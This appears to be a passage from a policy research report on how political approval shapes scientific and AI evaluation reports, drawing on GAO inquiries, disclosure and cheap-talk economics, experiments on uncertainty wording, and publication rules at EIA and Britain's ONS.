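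GAO's earlier report, published in April 2022, dealt with interference that staff had seen but not reported. Employees at the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health described incidents that they thought might have compromised scientific integrity in the pandemic response. GAO recommended that the agencies write down procedures for reporting such incidents and train staff to use them. A year later the health department had not carried out the recommendations, though it was drafting a new policy. When staff don't know how to report interference, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that it is rare.

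### Surveys of government scientists

Surveys can reach people who never complained. In January 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, presented a survey of federal climate scientists to the House Oversight Committee. In it, 150 scientists said they had personally experienced political interference at least once in the past five years, and the survey collected reports of at least 435 incidents.

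| What respondents "perceived or personally experienced" | Share |
|---|---|
| Pressure to remove "climate change", "global warming" or similar terms | 46% |
| Disappearance or unusual delay of websites, reports or other material | 38% |
| Officials' statements that misrepresented scientists' findings | 37% |

The phrase "perceived or personally experienced" makes these percentages hard to use. If an official deletes a paragraph from one scientist's report and 20 colleagues hear about it, all 21 can truthfully answer yes about a single edit. Scientists could also answer yes to the first question whether an official wanted to hide a finding or an editor preferred a different term.

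The percentages also depend on who replied. The House Oversight Committee repeated them without saying how many scientists the group had invited or how many had answered. Suppose that a survey goes to 1,000 scientists and 200 reply, of whom 46%, or 92 people, report pressure. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the other 800 experienced pressure, to about 89%, if all of them did. The usual margin of error does not account for this, because it assumes that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

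The share of scientists who report edits in a survey may be higher or lower than the true share. Scientists with a grievance have more reason to respond, particularly if the survey comes from a group that campaigns on the subject, which would make the reported share too high. Scientists who fear for their jobs may stay silent, which would make it too low. Respondents also can't report edits they never saw, such as a change that a press officer made after the scientists had finished.

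Inquiries depend less than surveys on people's impressions of what happened, because investigators can compare drafts and question the people who edited them. But investigators choose cases because something already looks wrong. GAO selected its six episodes partly because members of both parties had identified them as significant. A reader who knew only cases like these would overestimate how often officials distort a report. Inquiries also miss less visible cases, including any in which officials gave instructions by telephone or authors softened the first draft themselves.

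Counts of allegations over time are not a reliable measure of interference. GAO cites an analysis of reports of scientific integrity violations from the 1950s to 2018, which found that such reports appeared to be growing more frequent. Officials may have been interfering more often, or scientists and journalists may have become more willing to complain.

Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing cleared reports at random, obtaining every draft, and asking independent experts to judge each change without knowing who made it. The House committee had drafts but did not choose them at random or seek such a review. For AI evaluations, an auditor with access to the Department of Commerce's files could review every report this way, without sampling, because the department has published so few.

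## Models of why approval changes a report

Drafts and memos sometimes show what an official changed, but they seldom show why, and most approvers leave no drafts. Economists instead assume that an official has a certain goal, work out how the official would use control over a report to pursue it, and ask what a reader who knows about that control should believe. Their results depend on these assumptions, but they suggest what to look for when drafts are missing.

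### Why words grow vaguer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and can say anything about it, true or false, without penalty. A receiver acts on the message, but the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by behaving differently, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The messages can be more informative when their preferences are closer.

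Suppose risk runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and readers want to react in proportion to the true risk. An official wants them to react as if the risk were 10 points lower. If readers believed exact numbers, an official who knew the risk was 48 would report 38, so readers would stop believing them.

Readers can still believe a report that only places the risk in a range. Suppose the official calls any risk above 70 "high" and any other risk "not high". Readers then react as if the risk were at the middle of the range, which is 85 for "high" and 35 for "not high". If the risk is exactly 70, the official wants a reaction of 60, which is equally far from both, and has no reason to prefer either label. Above 70 the official does better with "high", and below 70 with "not high", so the official never gains by lying.

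Suppose the official wants a reaction b points below the truth. At a boundary t between a lower range of length L and an upper range of length U, readers react with t − L/2 or t + U/2. The official's preferred reaction, t − b, must lie halfway between these, which gives L − U = 4b, so each range is 4b longer than the one above it. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) derives the same rule for a sender who wants a reaction above the truth, so the ranges get longer going up.

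| Gap in preferences (b) | Most detailed ranges readers can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 points | Exact values |
| 5 points | 0–53, 53–87, 87–100 |
| 10 points | 0–70, 70–100 |
| 25 points or more | None, so the message is worthless |

The hypothetical model that completed 38 of 100 hacking tasks falls in the lowest range whether the gap is 5 or 10 points. "Moderate" could therefore be the most precise rating that a distrusted official can credibly give, and coarsening need not deceive anyone. The theory also predicts that an official who prefers to reassure will give precise warnings and vague reassurances. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*.

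An official may be able to rank risks credibly even when the official's claims about the size of each risk would not be believed. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one of them and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, because either answer leads to a sale equally often, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an official who wanted to minimize alarm might be believed when ranking hacking as a greater concern than biological weapons, as long as the official minded alarm about each equally.

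In a clearance chain, a message passes through several people with their own preferences. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, found that when nobody in the chain randomises, the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter and adding them cannot improve the information that arrives. The intermediaries in this theory only pass on messages, whereas actual reviewers also correct mistakes, so the theory's implication that removing a layer of review never hurts readers may not hold in practice.

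The assumption that senders can lie without penalty is extreme. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with the assumption in other work that senders can withhold information but cannot lie. An AI evaluation contains some claims that fit each assumption. Anyone can download an open-weight model and rerun a public benchmark, so publishing a false score is risky, but nobody can easily disprove a judgement such as "would probably give real help". This suggests that officials will blur judgements and omit scores more often than they falsify scores.

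### What silence should tell a reader

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume that anything he hides is bad news, so his best strategy is to reveal everything.

The same argument applies to an official who wants an AI model to look safe. Suppose results run from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous), all equally likely, and readers treat silence as the average of the results that officials would hide. If officials hid everything, readers would treat silence as a 3, so an official with a 1 or a 2 would publish. Readers would then treat silence as a 4, so an official with a 3 would publish. That would raise the average to 4.5, so an official with a 4 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only a 5 stays hidden and readers know that it is a 5.

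Milgrom's result depends on his stated assumption that the buyer can detect when the seller is concealing something. Investors often cannot tell whether a company's managers are hiding bad news or know nothing, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) links this uncertainty to partial disclosure. Readers of government evaluations have the same difficulty, because a missing report could be dangerous, confidential, unfinished or never begun.

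Suppose that one finding in five is "high risk" and the approver withholds all of those. The approver also holds back a share q of the other reports for innocent reasons. Bayes' rule then gives

P(high risk | silence) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

If q is 10%, then out of every 100 reports, 20 high-risk ones and 8 others are missing. The chance that a missing report is high risk is 20 in 28, or 71%.

| Other reports held back (q) | Missing reports per 100 | Chance that a missing report is high risk |
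|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 28 | 71% |
| 50% | 60 | 33% |
| 100% | 100 | 20% |

If the approver withholds every report, a missing report leaves readers with the 20% probability of high risk they started with. The approver can therefore hide high-risk reports without raising suspicion by withholding all the others too. If the approver withholds a share s of high-risk reports and a share q of the others, a missing report multiplies the odds of high risk by s/q. Because the increase depends only on this ratio, the odds rise tenfold whether the approver withholds 20% of high-risk reports and 2% of the others, or 100% and 10%.

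An official with something to hide therefore has a reason to hold back harmless reports too, although this also withholds the good news in them. The reported instruction to CAISI in June 2026 covered all its model reviews, so outsiders could learn nothing about any particular model from the halt alone. The same is true of the long absence of standalone reports on US models.

The drawbacks of publishing can also stop unravelling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that they must be large enough to leave some senders worse off than if everyone believed the worst about them. The danger of releasing a working attack method could be that great, but the drawbacks of posting an overall score are very small.

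A divided audience is another reason to withhold results. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe senders who dislike risk and don't know what their audience wants to hear. They publish middling results and withhold extreme ones in both directions, because an extreme result pleases one audience and upsets another. The Department of Commerce has a similar audience for its reports on Chinese AI. Some readers want proof of an American lead and others want proof of a threat, so a very weak or very strong result would displease one group. Bond and Zeng cite evidence that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked ones the most likely.

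All these arguments assume that readers reason carefully. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a simple game. They found that senders did withhold bad news, but that many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations get almost no such feedback, because withheld results seldom come out later. Readers ought to believe the 71% figure, but many will probably believe something closer to 20%.

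An approver can also publish a report but leave out some of the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes a naive reader, who assumes the published tests are the only ones, from a reader who suspects that others are missing. CAISI committed in advance to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reduced how far the two readers' beliefs could differ.

### Gatekeepers and binding rules

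*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) models a ruler who can block news stories, at some expense, before they reach citizens who might revolt. Journalists discover news only some of the time. The ruler blocks every story worse than some threshold, and citizens think less of the regime when they hear nothing. If journalists usually find the news, citizens find silence more suspicious, so the ruler blocks only the very worst stories. If CAISI tested every major AI model on a known schedule, officials would similarly have a reason to let moderately bad results through.

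The ruler would gain by committing in advance to censor slightly less. When deciding story by story, the ruler ignores that habitual blocking makes every silence look worse. An official might therefore benefit from a rule limiting their own veto. Shadmehr and Bernhardt also describe earlier work in which a government bribes the media to hide bad news, but only if there are few enough outlets to afford. US officials can stop CAISI from publishing, but they would have to persuade Britain to stop AISI.

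A binding rule can also make a vague label believable. Suppose that 180 of 900 AI models are dangerous, and that businesses avoid any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If an official called all 900 "acceptable", each labelled model would have a 20% chance of being dangerous, and businesses would ignore the label. If the official instead committed to labelling all 720 safe models and only 80 of the dangerous ones, exactly 10% of the 800 labelled models would be dangerous. Businesses would then accept all 800, even though they know the rule. Without the commitment, the official would be tempted to label the other 100 as well, and businesses would ignore the label again.

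*Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) shows when a sender with information on a continuous scale does best by grouping everything on the favourable side of a cutoff and revealing the rest case by case. If the sender only wants acceptance, this rule is best when the audience's own standards cluster around one typical value. Officials who applied it to AI reports would give safe and borderline models the same reassuring label and describe the worst ones accurately. Shadmehr and Bernhardt's ruler, who cannot commit to a rule in advance, hides the worst news instead. If officials behave in these ways, a published rule would tend to make reassurances less precise, and a case-by-case veto would tend to remove warnings.

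The label in the example leaves businesses barely willing to accept a model. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies users who respond more erratically and would accept such an offer only half the time. A platform that wants acceptance should then give its label to fewer options, which makes the label more convincing. A labelling rule designed for perfectly rational users can achieve as little as 50% of what the platform could get if it knew how rational its users were, while the best cautious rule always achieves at least 89.96%. An official addressing busy readers may therefore have a selfish reason to be more open.

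### One approver or twenty

Clearance involves a few people, but any government can hold up a sentence in an IPCC summary. If each of n governments objects with probability p, independently of the others, the sentence passes without objection with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, this probability is 95% with one approver and 0.95^20, or about 36%, with 20.

If all 195 IPCC members behaved this way, only about one sentence in 22,000 would pass unchanged, far fewer than actually do. Most delegations say little, and objections are correlated. Governments with similar economies dislike the same sentences, and some stay silent because Saudi Arabia will object for them. If the 20 governments formed four blocs of five that always agreed, 81% of sentences would pass, and if all 20 always agreed, 95% would.

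Opposed interests have the reverse effect. If 20 governments each object to 5% of sentences, and no two object to the same one, then every sentence draws an objection. At the same 5% rate, the share of sentences that pass without objection can therefore range from 0% to 95%, depending on how much the objections overlap.

Chairs and side deals change how often each government objects to a sentence. If a chair talks governments out of three in every five objections, or governments trade that many away, the objection rate falls from 5% to 2% and 67% of sentences pass. But the prospect of trading also gives governments a reason to raise objections they don't care about, so that they have something to give up. If that doubles the rate from 5% to 10%, only 12% of sentences pass.

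Needing wide consent can also affect how much evidence the audience gets. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, showed that a voting rule affects how much information a politician supplies about a proposal. Authors who must satisfy every government may explain more than authors who need one signature, which would fit the growth of IPCC summaries during approval.

### Edits that authors make first

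An author who expects an objection can submit a weaker sentence from the start. Suppose the strong sentence is worth 1 to the author and the weak one is worth w, a number between 0 and 1. The strong sentence survives approval with probability s and the weak one with probability t, and a sentence that fails is deleted. The author will submit the weak sentence if tw is greater than s.

Suppose that each of 20 governments independently has a 5% chance of objecting to the strong sentence and a 1% chance of objecting to the weak one, and that any objection blocks the sentence. The strong sentence then has a 36% chance of approval and the weak one 82%, so the author will choose the weak sentence if it is worth more than 44% as much as the strong one. With a single approver and the same objection rates, the threshold is 96%. An author who values the weak sentence 60% as much as the strong one would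 therefore choose it when 20 governments must approve the report, but not when there is a single approver.

A count of edits can mislead for the same reason. In a hypothetical case, the value of the weak sentence stays at 60% and the approver always accepts it.

| Chance that the approver would reject the strong sentence | Author submits | Visible deletions | Readers get the strong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
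| 0% | Strong | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | Strong | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | Strong | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | Weak | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | Weak | 0% | 0% |

Deletions increase with the approver's power until the chance of rejection reaches 40%, then drop to zero. The record therefore shows no deletions both when the approver would reject nothing and when the approver would reject nearly everything. If there were many authors who valued the weak sentence differently, deletions would decline gradually, but a low count would still be ambiguous. An AI evaluation with no documented edits may therefore have been subject to no political influence or to a great deal of it.

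The result depends on what happens after the approver objects. If the author can fall back on the weak sentence, trying the strong one first is worth s + (1 − s)w, which is more than w whenever s is above zero. Authors would then have no reason to soften in advance, except to save time or goodwill. They might even start with an exaggerated sentence so they have something to concede, in which case counting edits would overestimate the approver's influence.

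Authors in a hierarchy must also decide whom to write for. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* identifies two natural strategies: persuading the person immediately above, and persuading whoever is hardest to persuade. A CAISSI scientist who followed the second strategy might write for a White House office that never marks up the draft.

### When approvers soften and when they harden

Whether an approver wants a risk to look larger or smaller depends on who pays for the finding. Suppose an edit changes the risk that readers perceive by x points. Each extra point brings the approver a benefit B, such as support for a favoured policy, and a cost C, such as new rules for an allied industry. Larger distortions are easier to expose, so let the expected penalty be kx²/2. The approver gains

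(B − C)x − kx²/2,

which is greatest when x = (B − C)/k. The approver hardens the finding if B exceeds C and softens it if C exceeds B. If B is 3, C is 1 and k is 0.5, the approver adds four points of alarm.

Only consequences that the approver feels influence the edits. The White House officials who softened climate reports served an administration that opposed costly limits on emissions. Officials hardened the Iraq papers, which supported a policy that their governments already favoured. An unwelcome finding about an American AI model would burden companies that the administration wants to help, while one about a Chinese model would burden their competitors. B and C apply to each claim rather than to the whole report. In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, for instance, an official could gain by hardening the claim about one risk and softening the claim about another.

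Fear of blame can instead lead officials to keep a warning that hurts an ally, or even add one. Officials who will still be in office when an attack happens have reason to fear having called the risk low. This fear is weaker among those who expect to leave within months.

The approver's motive also affects how readers should interpret missing results. An approver who gains from alarm will withhold reassuring results, so a missing result becomes a sign of safety. If the Department of Commerce still stood to gain from alarming figures on Chinese government narratives, the absence of such figures from CAISI's 2026 evaluations suggests that the new results were mild or that CAISI had not run the tests. This inference fails if the department's interests had changed.

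### Testing the predictions

Some of the models' assumptions are clearly wrong for government reports. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender knows the true risk, but a political appointee may not understand the result and may edit by instinct. Readers may misjudge which way an official leans, and officials in the same department may lean in different directions. The models also don't account for indecision, which the former State Department official blamed for the delay to the DeepSeek-R1 results.

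The prediction that governments mainly ask to soften findings whose costs they would bear is the easiest to test with existing records, because the written comments on the 2022 IPCC mitigation summary name the governments that made them. Researchers could have coders who cannot see the names mark each request as softening or hardening, then check whether the softening requests fit the prediction.

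Outsiders could test for selective silence about open-weight models if CAISI had to register each evaluation before starting it. They would know which reports were missing, and could download the unreported models, run public benchmarks on them and compare the scores with those of the models CAISI did report on. A consistent difference would suggest selection, although outsiders could not run the confidential tests.

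Detecting anticipatory editing requires access to first drafts. An auditor could compare how the same scientists worded similar scores in those drafts before and after CAISSI's reporting lines changed in autumn 2026. If they used weaker words for equal results after the change, while their approvers made no more edits than before, the softening would have moved into the first draft.

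## Experiments on how readers understand confidence words and caveats

An edit changes what readers believe only if they would have understood the original wording differently. Psychologists have tested this by showing people short texts that express uncertainty in words, numbers or ranges and asking how they interpret them. The main experiments used climate, health or economic statistics, but they varied the same features that an official might change in an AI evaluation.

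### What readers think "very likely" means

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report on physical science. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the authors had in mind. Among those who saw "very likely" without a number beside it, the median answer was 86%, just below the official minimum of 90%, but a quarter thought it meant less than 70%.

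Volunteers generally interpreted the phrases as probabilities too close to 50%. The median answer for "very unlikely", which means less than 10%, was 33%. The experiment may exaggerate this error because Budescu and colleagues reworded some sentences as double negatives, such as one stating that heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent.

Letting volunteers consult the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the official range beside each phrase helped more, moving the median answer for "very likely" to 90% and for "very unlikely" to 17%. The share of answers outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, a drop of less than a quarter.

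A later study in 24 countries and 17 languages collected almost 11,000 responses and found the same pull towards 50% in every sample. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that about 19% of answers for "very likely" matched the official meaning when people saw only words, and about 37% did when the sentence also gave the numerical range. Across all four phrases, the share rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most answers therefore fell outside the official range even when the sentence included it. Some people may have given their own opinion of the climate claim instead of what the sentence meant.

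Budescu thinks the IPCC's definitions are partly to blame, because they give "very likely" a narrower and more extreme range than it has in ordinary speech. When the researchers rescored the British and Australian answers using ranges based on everyday usage, about 40% matched, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions.

The size of the problem varies between countries. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers' did. By contrast, Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* found that Americans gave only very slightly higher estimates than Britons in a large online quiz on probability phrases.

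Readers can misunderstand a confidence term without objecting to it, because a sentence containing "very likely" still makes sense to someone who thinks the phrase means 70%. An author who helped draft the IPCC's 2014 mitigation summary nevertheless saw no need to change the terms. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had "raised any serious objection".

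### How IPCC authors read their own terms

Scientists who write for the IPCC also disagree about what its terms mean. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked experts working on the sixth assessment to give a probability range for two likelihood terms, each combined with two levels of confidence (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022).

| Phrase | Official range | Experts' ranges that fell inside it |
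|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Under the IPCC's rules, the confidence level does not change what "likely" means. But when the label was "medium" instead of "high", the experts moved both ends of their ranges towards 50% and made the ranges about three percentage points wider. This is a sensible reaction to weaker evidence, and it means that an official can change the probability readers infer by lowering only the confidence label.

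Experts' training and habits seem to affect how they interpret confidence words. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the IPCC's guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so the exact percentage is unreliable. Earth scientists gave more accurate ranges than social scientists did. Among experts who named a single discipline, 29% matched the guidance on none of the eight items, compared with 8% of those who named several. Biologists, security specialists and computer scientists working on the same AI evaluation could also interpret confidence words differently, before any official sees the report.

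### Whether caveats cost trust

A common argument for cutting caveats is that they confuse or alarm the public, or make an agency look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested parts of this argument in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 for the number alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement.

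In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test on 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care. One group also saw the range, 10% to 34%, and another saw a vague sentence. The table shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations (one is roughly 1.4 points on the seven-point scale).

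| What the text added to the figure | Trust in the number, 2020 | Trust in the number, 2023 | Trust in the source, 2020 | Trust in the source, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| A sentence stating that the figure was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The range reduced trust in the number by about a fifth of a point and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered both kinds of trust more than the range did. A small drop in trust in the number isn't necessarily bad, since a figure that could be anywhere from 10% to 34% deserves less trust than an exact one.

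These results also held outside a survey panel. In October 2019 van der Bles and colleagues arranged for visitors to the BBC News website to see different versions of a real article on unemployment. Of the 1,531 who answered questions about it, those who had read "between 3.7% and 4.1%" saw the figure as less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. The range did not affect their mood either. This is some evidence against the claim that uncertainty alarms people, although an unemployment rate is less frightening than an AI-assisted attack.

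Some of the evidence supports officials who worry about caveats. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental health risks in which between 8% and 20% of participants thought ranges made the government look dishonest or incompetent, though a larger share took them as a sign of honesty and competence. It also describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening, where a confidence interval confused women in the less educated groups and reduced their trust.

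The trust experiments are also limited because they tested only uncertainty about a number. Many important caveats in AI evaluations concern the test that produced the number, such as a simulated network that had no active defenders. Readers might react quite differently to those caveats.

### Officials as readers

Few participants in these experiments had a decision to make. Most read a sentence or a short article for a small payment and lost nothing by misreading it. A minister has advisers who can explain a term, but may have less time and firmer opinions than they did.

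In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them negotiators, for the probability of different amounts of warming by 2100. They then showed them a range of model forecasts for a particular path of emissions and asked again. Only 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly. On average, the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs, though some may have doubted that emissions would follow that path.

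Policymakers who saw each model's estimate as a dot beside the range moved closer to the forecasts in three of the four temperature bands. The 140 business students who did the same exercise had followed the forecasts more closely to begin with, and the extra detail made no difference to them. Results from students or survey panels may therefore underestimate how much officials benefit from detail.

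Officials also judge uncertainty poorly when they make their own estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian security officials from over forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' scores.

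The same officials tended to favor whichever claim the question stated. For instance, half were asked how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half were asked the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. Readers may therefore react slightly differently to an evaluation of whether a model would help attackers than to an evaluation of whether it would fail to help them.

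In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral consequences of probabilistic precision* found that participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more open to gathering information first. This contradicts the fear that false precision will encourage recklessness, which leads some officials to resist numbers. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. These results suggest that evaluators should give officials numbers but be wary of numbers that officials supply during clearance.

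None of these experiments used a statement about AI risk. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that most local policymakers feel inadequately informed about AI, so officials may have weaker prior beliefs about it than climate negotiators have about warming. If so, the wording of an AI report could influence them more.

### What three edits would cost a reader

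Replacing a number with a word probably does the most harm. Suppose evaluators estimate a 92% chance that a model would help attackers, and an agency restricts any model above 70%. Every reader who accepts the estimate will favour restriction. If an official changes the figure to "very likely", and readers interpret the phrase as the Illinois volunteers did, about a quarter will put the risk below 70% and see no need for restriction.

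Replacing a numerical probability with words makes it less precise, and also tends to make readers take high probabilities as lower and low ones as higher. If a 5% chance of a catastrophe becomes "very unlikely", many readers will take it to mean something well above 10%. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found a related effect on behaviour in a laboratory, where people put lower prices on uncertain options with medium or high chances when they received those chances in words instead of numbers. The shift towards 50% has appeared in so many countries that its direction is fairly certain, but its size among officials reading a full report is much less certain.

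Removing an interval probably matters less to most readers, because many learn little from it. In one of the 2020 experiments, halving or doubling the width of a range did not change how uncertain people thought the figure was. In a British study of 2,309 people, Kerr and colleagues found that those who saw a range for Covid-19 deaths did not think the number was more uncertain than those who saw no range. The interval matters more to a reader who is checking the result against a warning level. Concern for public trust is a weak reason to remove it, since a range reduces trust so little. Replacing the interval with a general remark that "the results are uncertain" would be worse than keeping or deleting it, because readers would trust the number less without learning how far off it might be.

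Changing "very high confidence" to "high confidence" probably has the smallest effect on general readers, but this is the least certain of the three judgements because none of these experiments compared those two labels. The nearest evidence is the shift of a few percentage points when IPCC experts saw "medium" instead of "high". Lay readers may miss such a small step, since 64% of the Illinois volunteers put at least some of the four likelihood phrases in the wrong order when the text gave no numbers. Many readers of the summary might therefore not have noticed the one-step change that China and the IPCC's authors argued over for days in 2007.

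## Rules that let experts publish without approval

A rule that limits officials' control of a report can protect its wording, its timing or the decision to publish it, but few rules protect all three. If CAISI's scientists had controlled their wording completely in June 2026, officials could still have told them to stop publishing.

### An energy agency that needs no approval

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which Congress created in 1977 as part of the Department of Energy, publishes energy statistics and long-term projections. Its head, the Administrator, does not need "the approval of any other officer or employee of the United States" for the substance of statistical and forecasting reports, under the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) describes EIA's legal protections as the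 strongest among the 13 main federal statistical agencies.

The scientists who test AI models at the Department of Commerce have no comparable exemption. A departmental order also protects the substance of their research, but it requires the agency head's approval before publication. Unlike EIA's exemption, which is a law, the order can be repealed without Congress.

However, the exemption belongs to the Administrator, not to the analysts who write the reports. The President appoints the Administrator with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at will. The law requires the Administrator to have relevant professional experience, but it does not stop a nervous Administrator from cutting an analyst's findings or asking the White House to comment on them.

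In April 2025, EIA's leaders published the *Annual Energy Outlook*, a set of projections to 2050, without the written analysis that normally explains it, according to ProPublica's *The Latest Trump and DOGE Casualty*. The contents pages of the 53-page draft analysis said that renewable sources would meet most of the growth in electricity demand and that coal generation would fall "close to zero". Staff said their leaders feared that drawing attention to such findings would make the agency a target for the Trump administration, and one said that publishing only the numbers would anger fewer people.

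EIA's spokesman denied this and said the agency had wanted to publish its results sooner. That could explain why it dropped an unfinished text, but it is a weaker reason for cancelling the usual hour-long launch event, which would hardly have delayed the data. If the staff are right, EIA edited its work in anticipation of objections, even though it needs nobody's approval to publish.

The law still made a difference, because hundreds of tables and charts were already public when the Department of Energy attacked the projections in a press release on the day they came out. Readers got the numbers without the interpretation. The equivalent in AI testing would be to publish "38 of 100 hacking tasks" without the judgement that the model "would probably give real help" to an attacker.

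A government can also stop a report without reading it, by removing the people who write it. More than 100 of EIA's 350 staff left in early 2025 after dismissals and buyout offers. EIA cancelled that year's *International Energy Outlook* because of these losses, according to an internal email from April. By August the agency described the report as delayed, possibly until January, according to Reuters' *US energy data agency, after staff cuts, delays reports on uranium* (2025). EIA did not answer Reuters' question about whether staff cuts were the cause. The American Statistical Association found that EIA's flat budget of $135 million bought 16% less than its 2009 budget.

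The written analysis returned in 2026 under a new Administrator, Tristan Abbey, who had worked on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects falling coal use in every scenario and falling oil use in most, so the new leadership did not remove those findings. It did rename the main projection from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline". The new name helps readers see that the projection assumes current laws stay in force and so is not a forecast, but it also makes an unwelcome result easier to dismiss.

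Outsiders can check the U.S. Energy Information Administration's projections because the agency has published the code for the model that produces them. Federal law also requires the agency to release adequate documentation at the same time as each statistical or forecasting report. AI testers could follow this rule only in part, since publishing their test questions would spoil the test.

### British statistics and early access

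Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) releases its main economic figures at scheduled times, so anyone can notice a late one. Until 2017, ministers and selected officials received many of the figures 24 hours early. The figures were "in their final form", so early access gave no formal power to edit them. It was meant to let ministers prepare their comments, but it also gave them a day to plan a competing announcement or complain to the statisticians.

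The number of people who saw gross domestic product figures before their release grew from ten or eleven in 2006–09 to about 50 in 2015–17. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) obtained these counts through a freedom of information request and reported them in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*.

Some statistics may have leaked before their release. PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics* describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 172 releases between 2011 and 2016 that differed from analysts' forecasts. Markets had already moved in the right direction before 59.7% of them, or about 103. Chance would give about 86. If the releases were independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries.

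In *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017*, Pullinger (2017), the National Statistician, announced that early access would end from 1 July. He had concluded that the damage to public trust outweighed any benefit. In *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017*, Norgrove (2017) welcomed the decision on behalf of the UK Statistics Authority and called equal access a "fundamental principle".

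Kurov and colleagues compared movements in the pound-dollar exchange rate before and after the change, using data from 2012 to 2019. Before the change, the pound started moving about half an hour ahead of three major releases (consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production), in the direction the figures would justify. This early movement made up 42% of the total reaction on average. After the change, movement ahead of the main ONS releases fell by about 94%, and the reaction on release grew by 32%.

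Two private business surveys serve as a comparison, because officials had never seen them early. The pound had not moved ahead of those surveys before 2017. Its reaction to them weakened afterwards, so markets had not simply become more sensitive to British news. Kurov and colleagues cannot prove that officials leaked, but skilled forecasters would have kept their advantage after July 2017, and it disappeared.

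This is good evidence that a rule about access can change behaviour quickly. But the evidence is about leaks, and does not show that ministers ever altered figures or stopped altering them. The same precaution would suit AI evaluations, because their results could move the share price of the company whose model the government tested.

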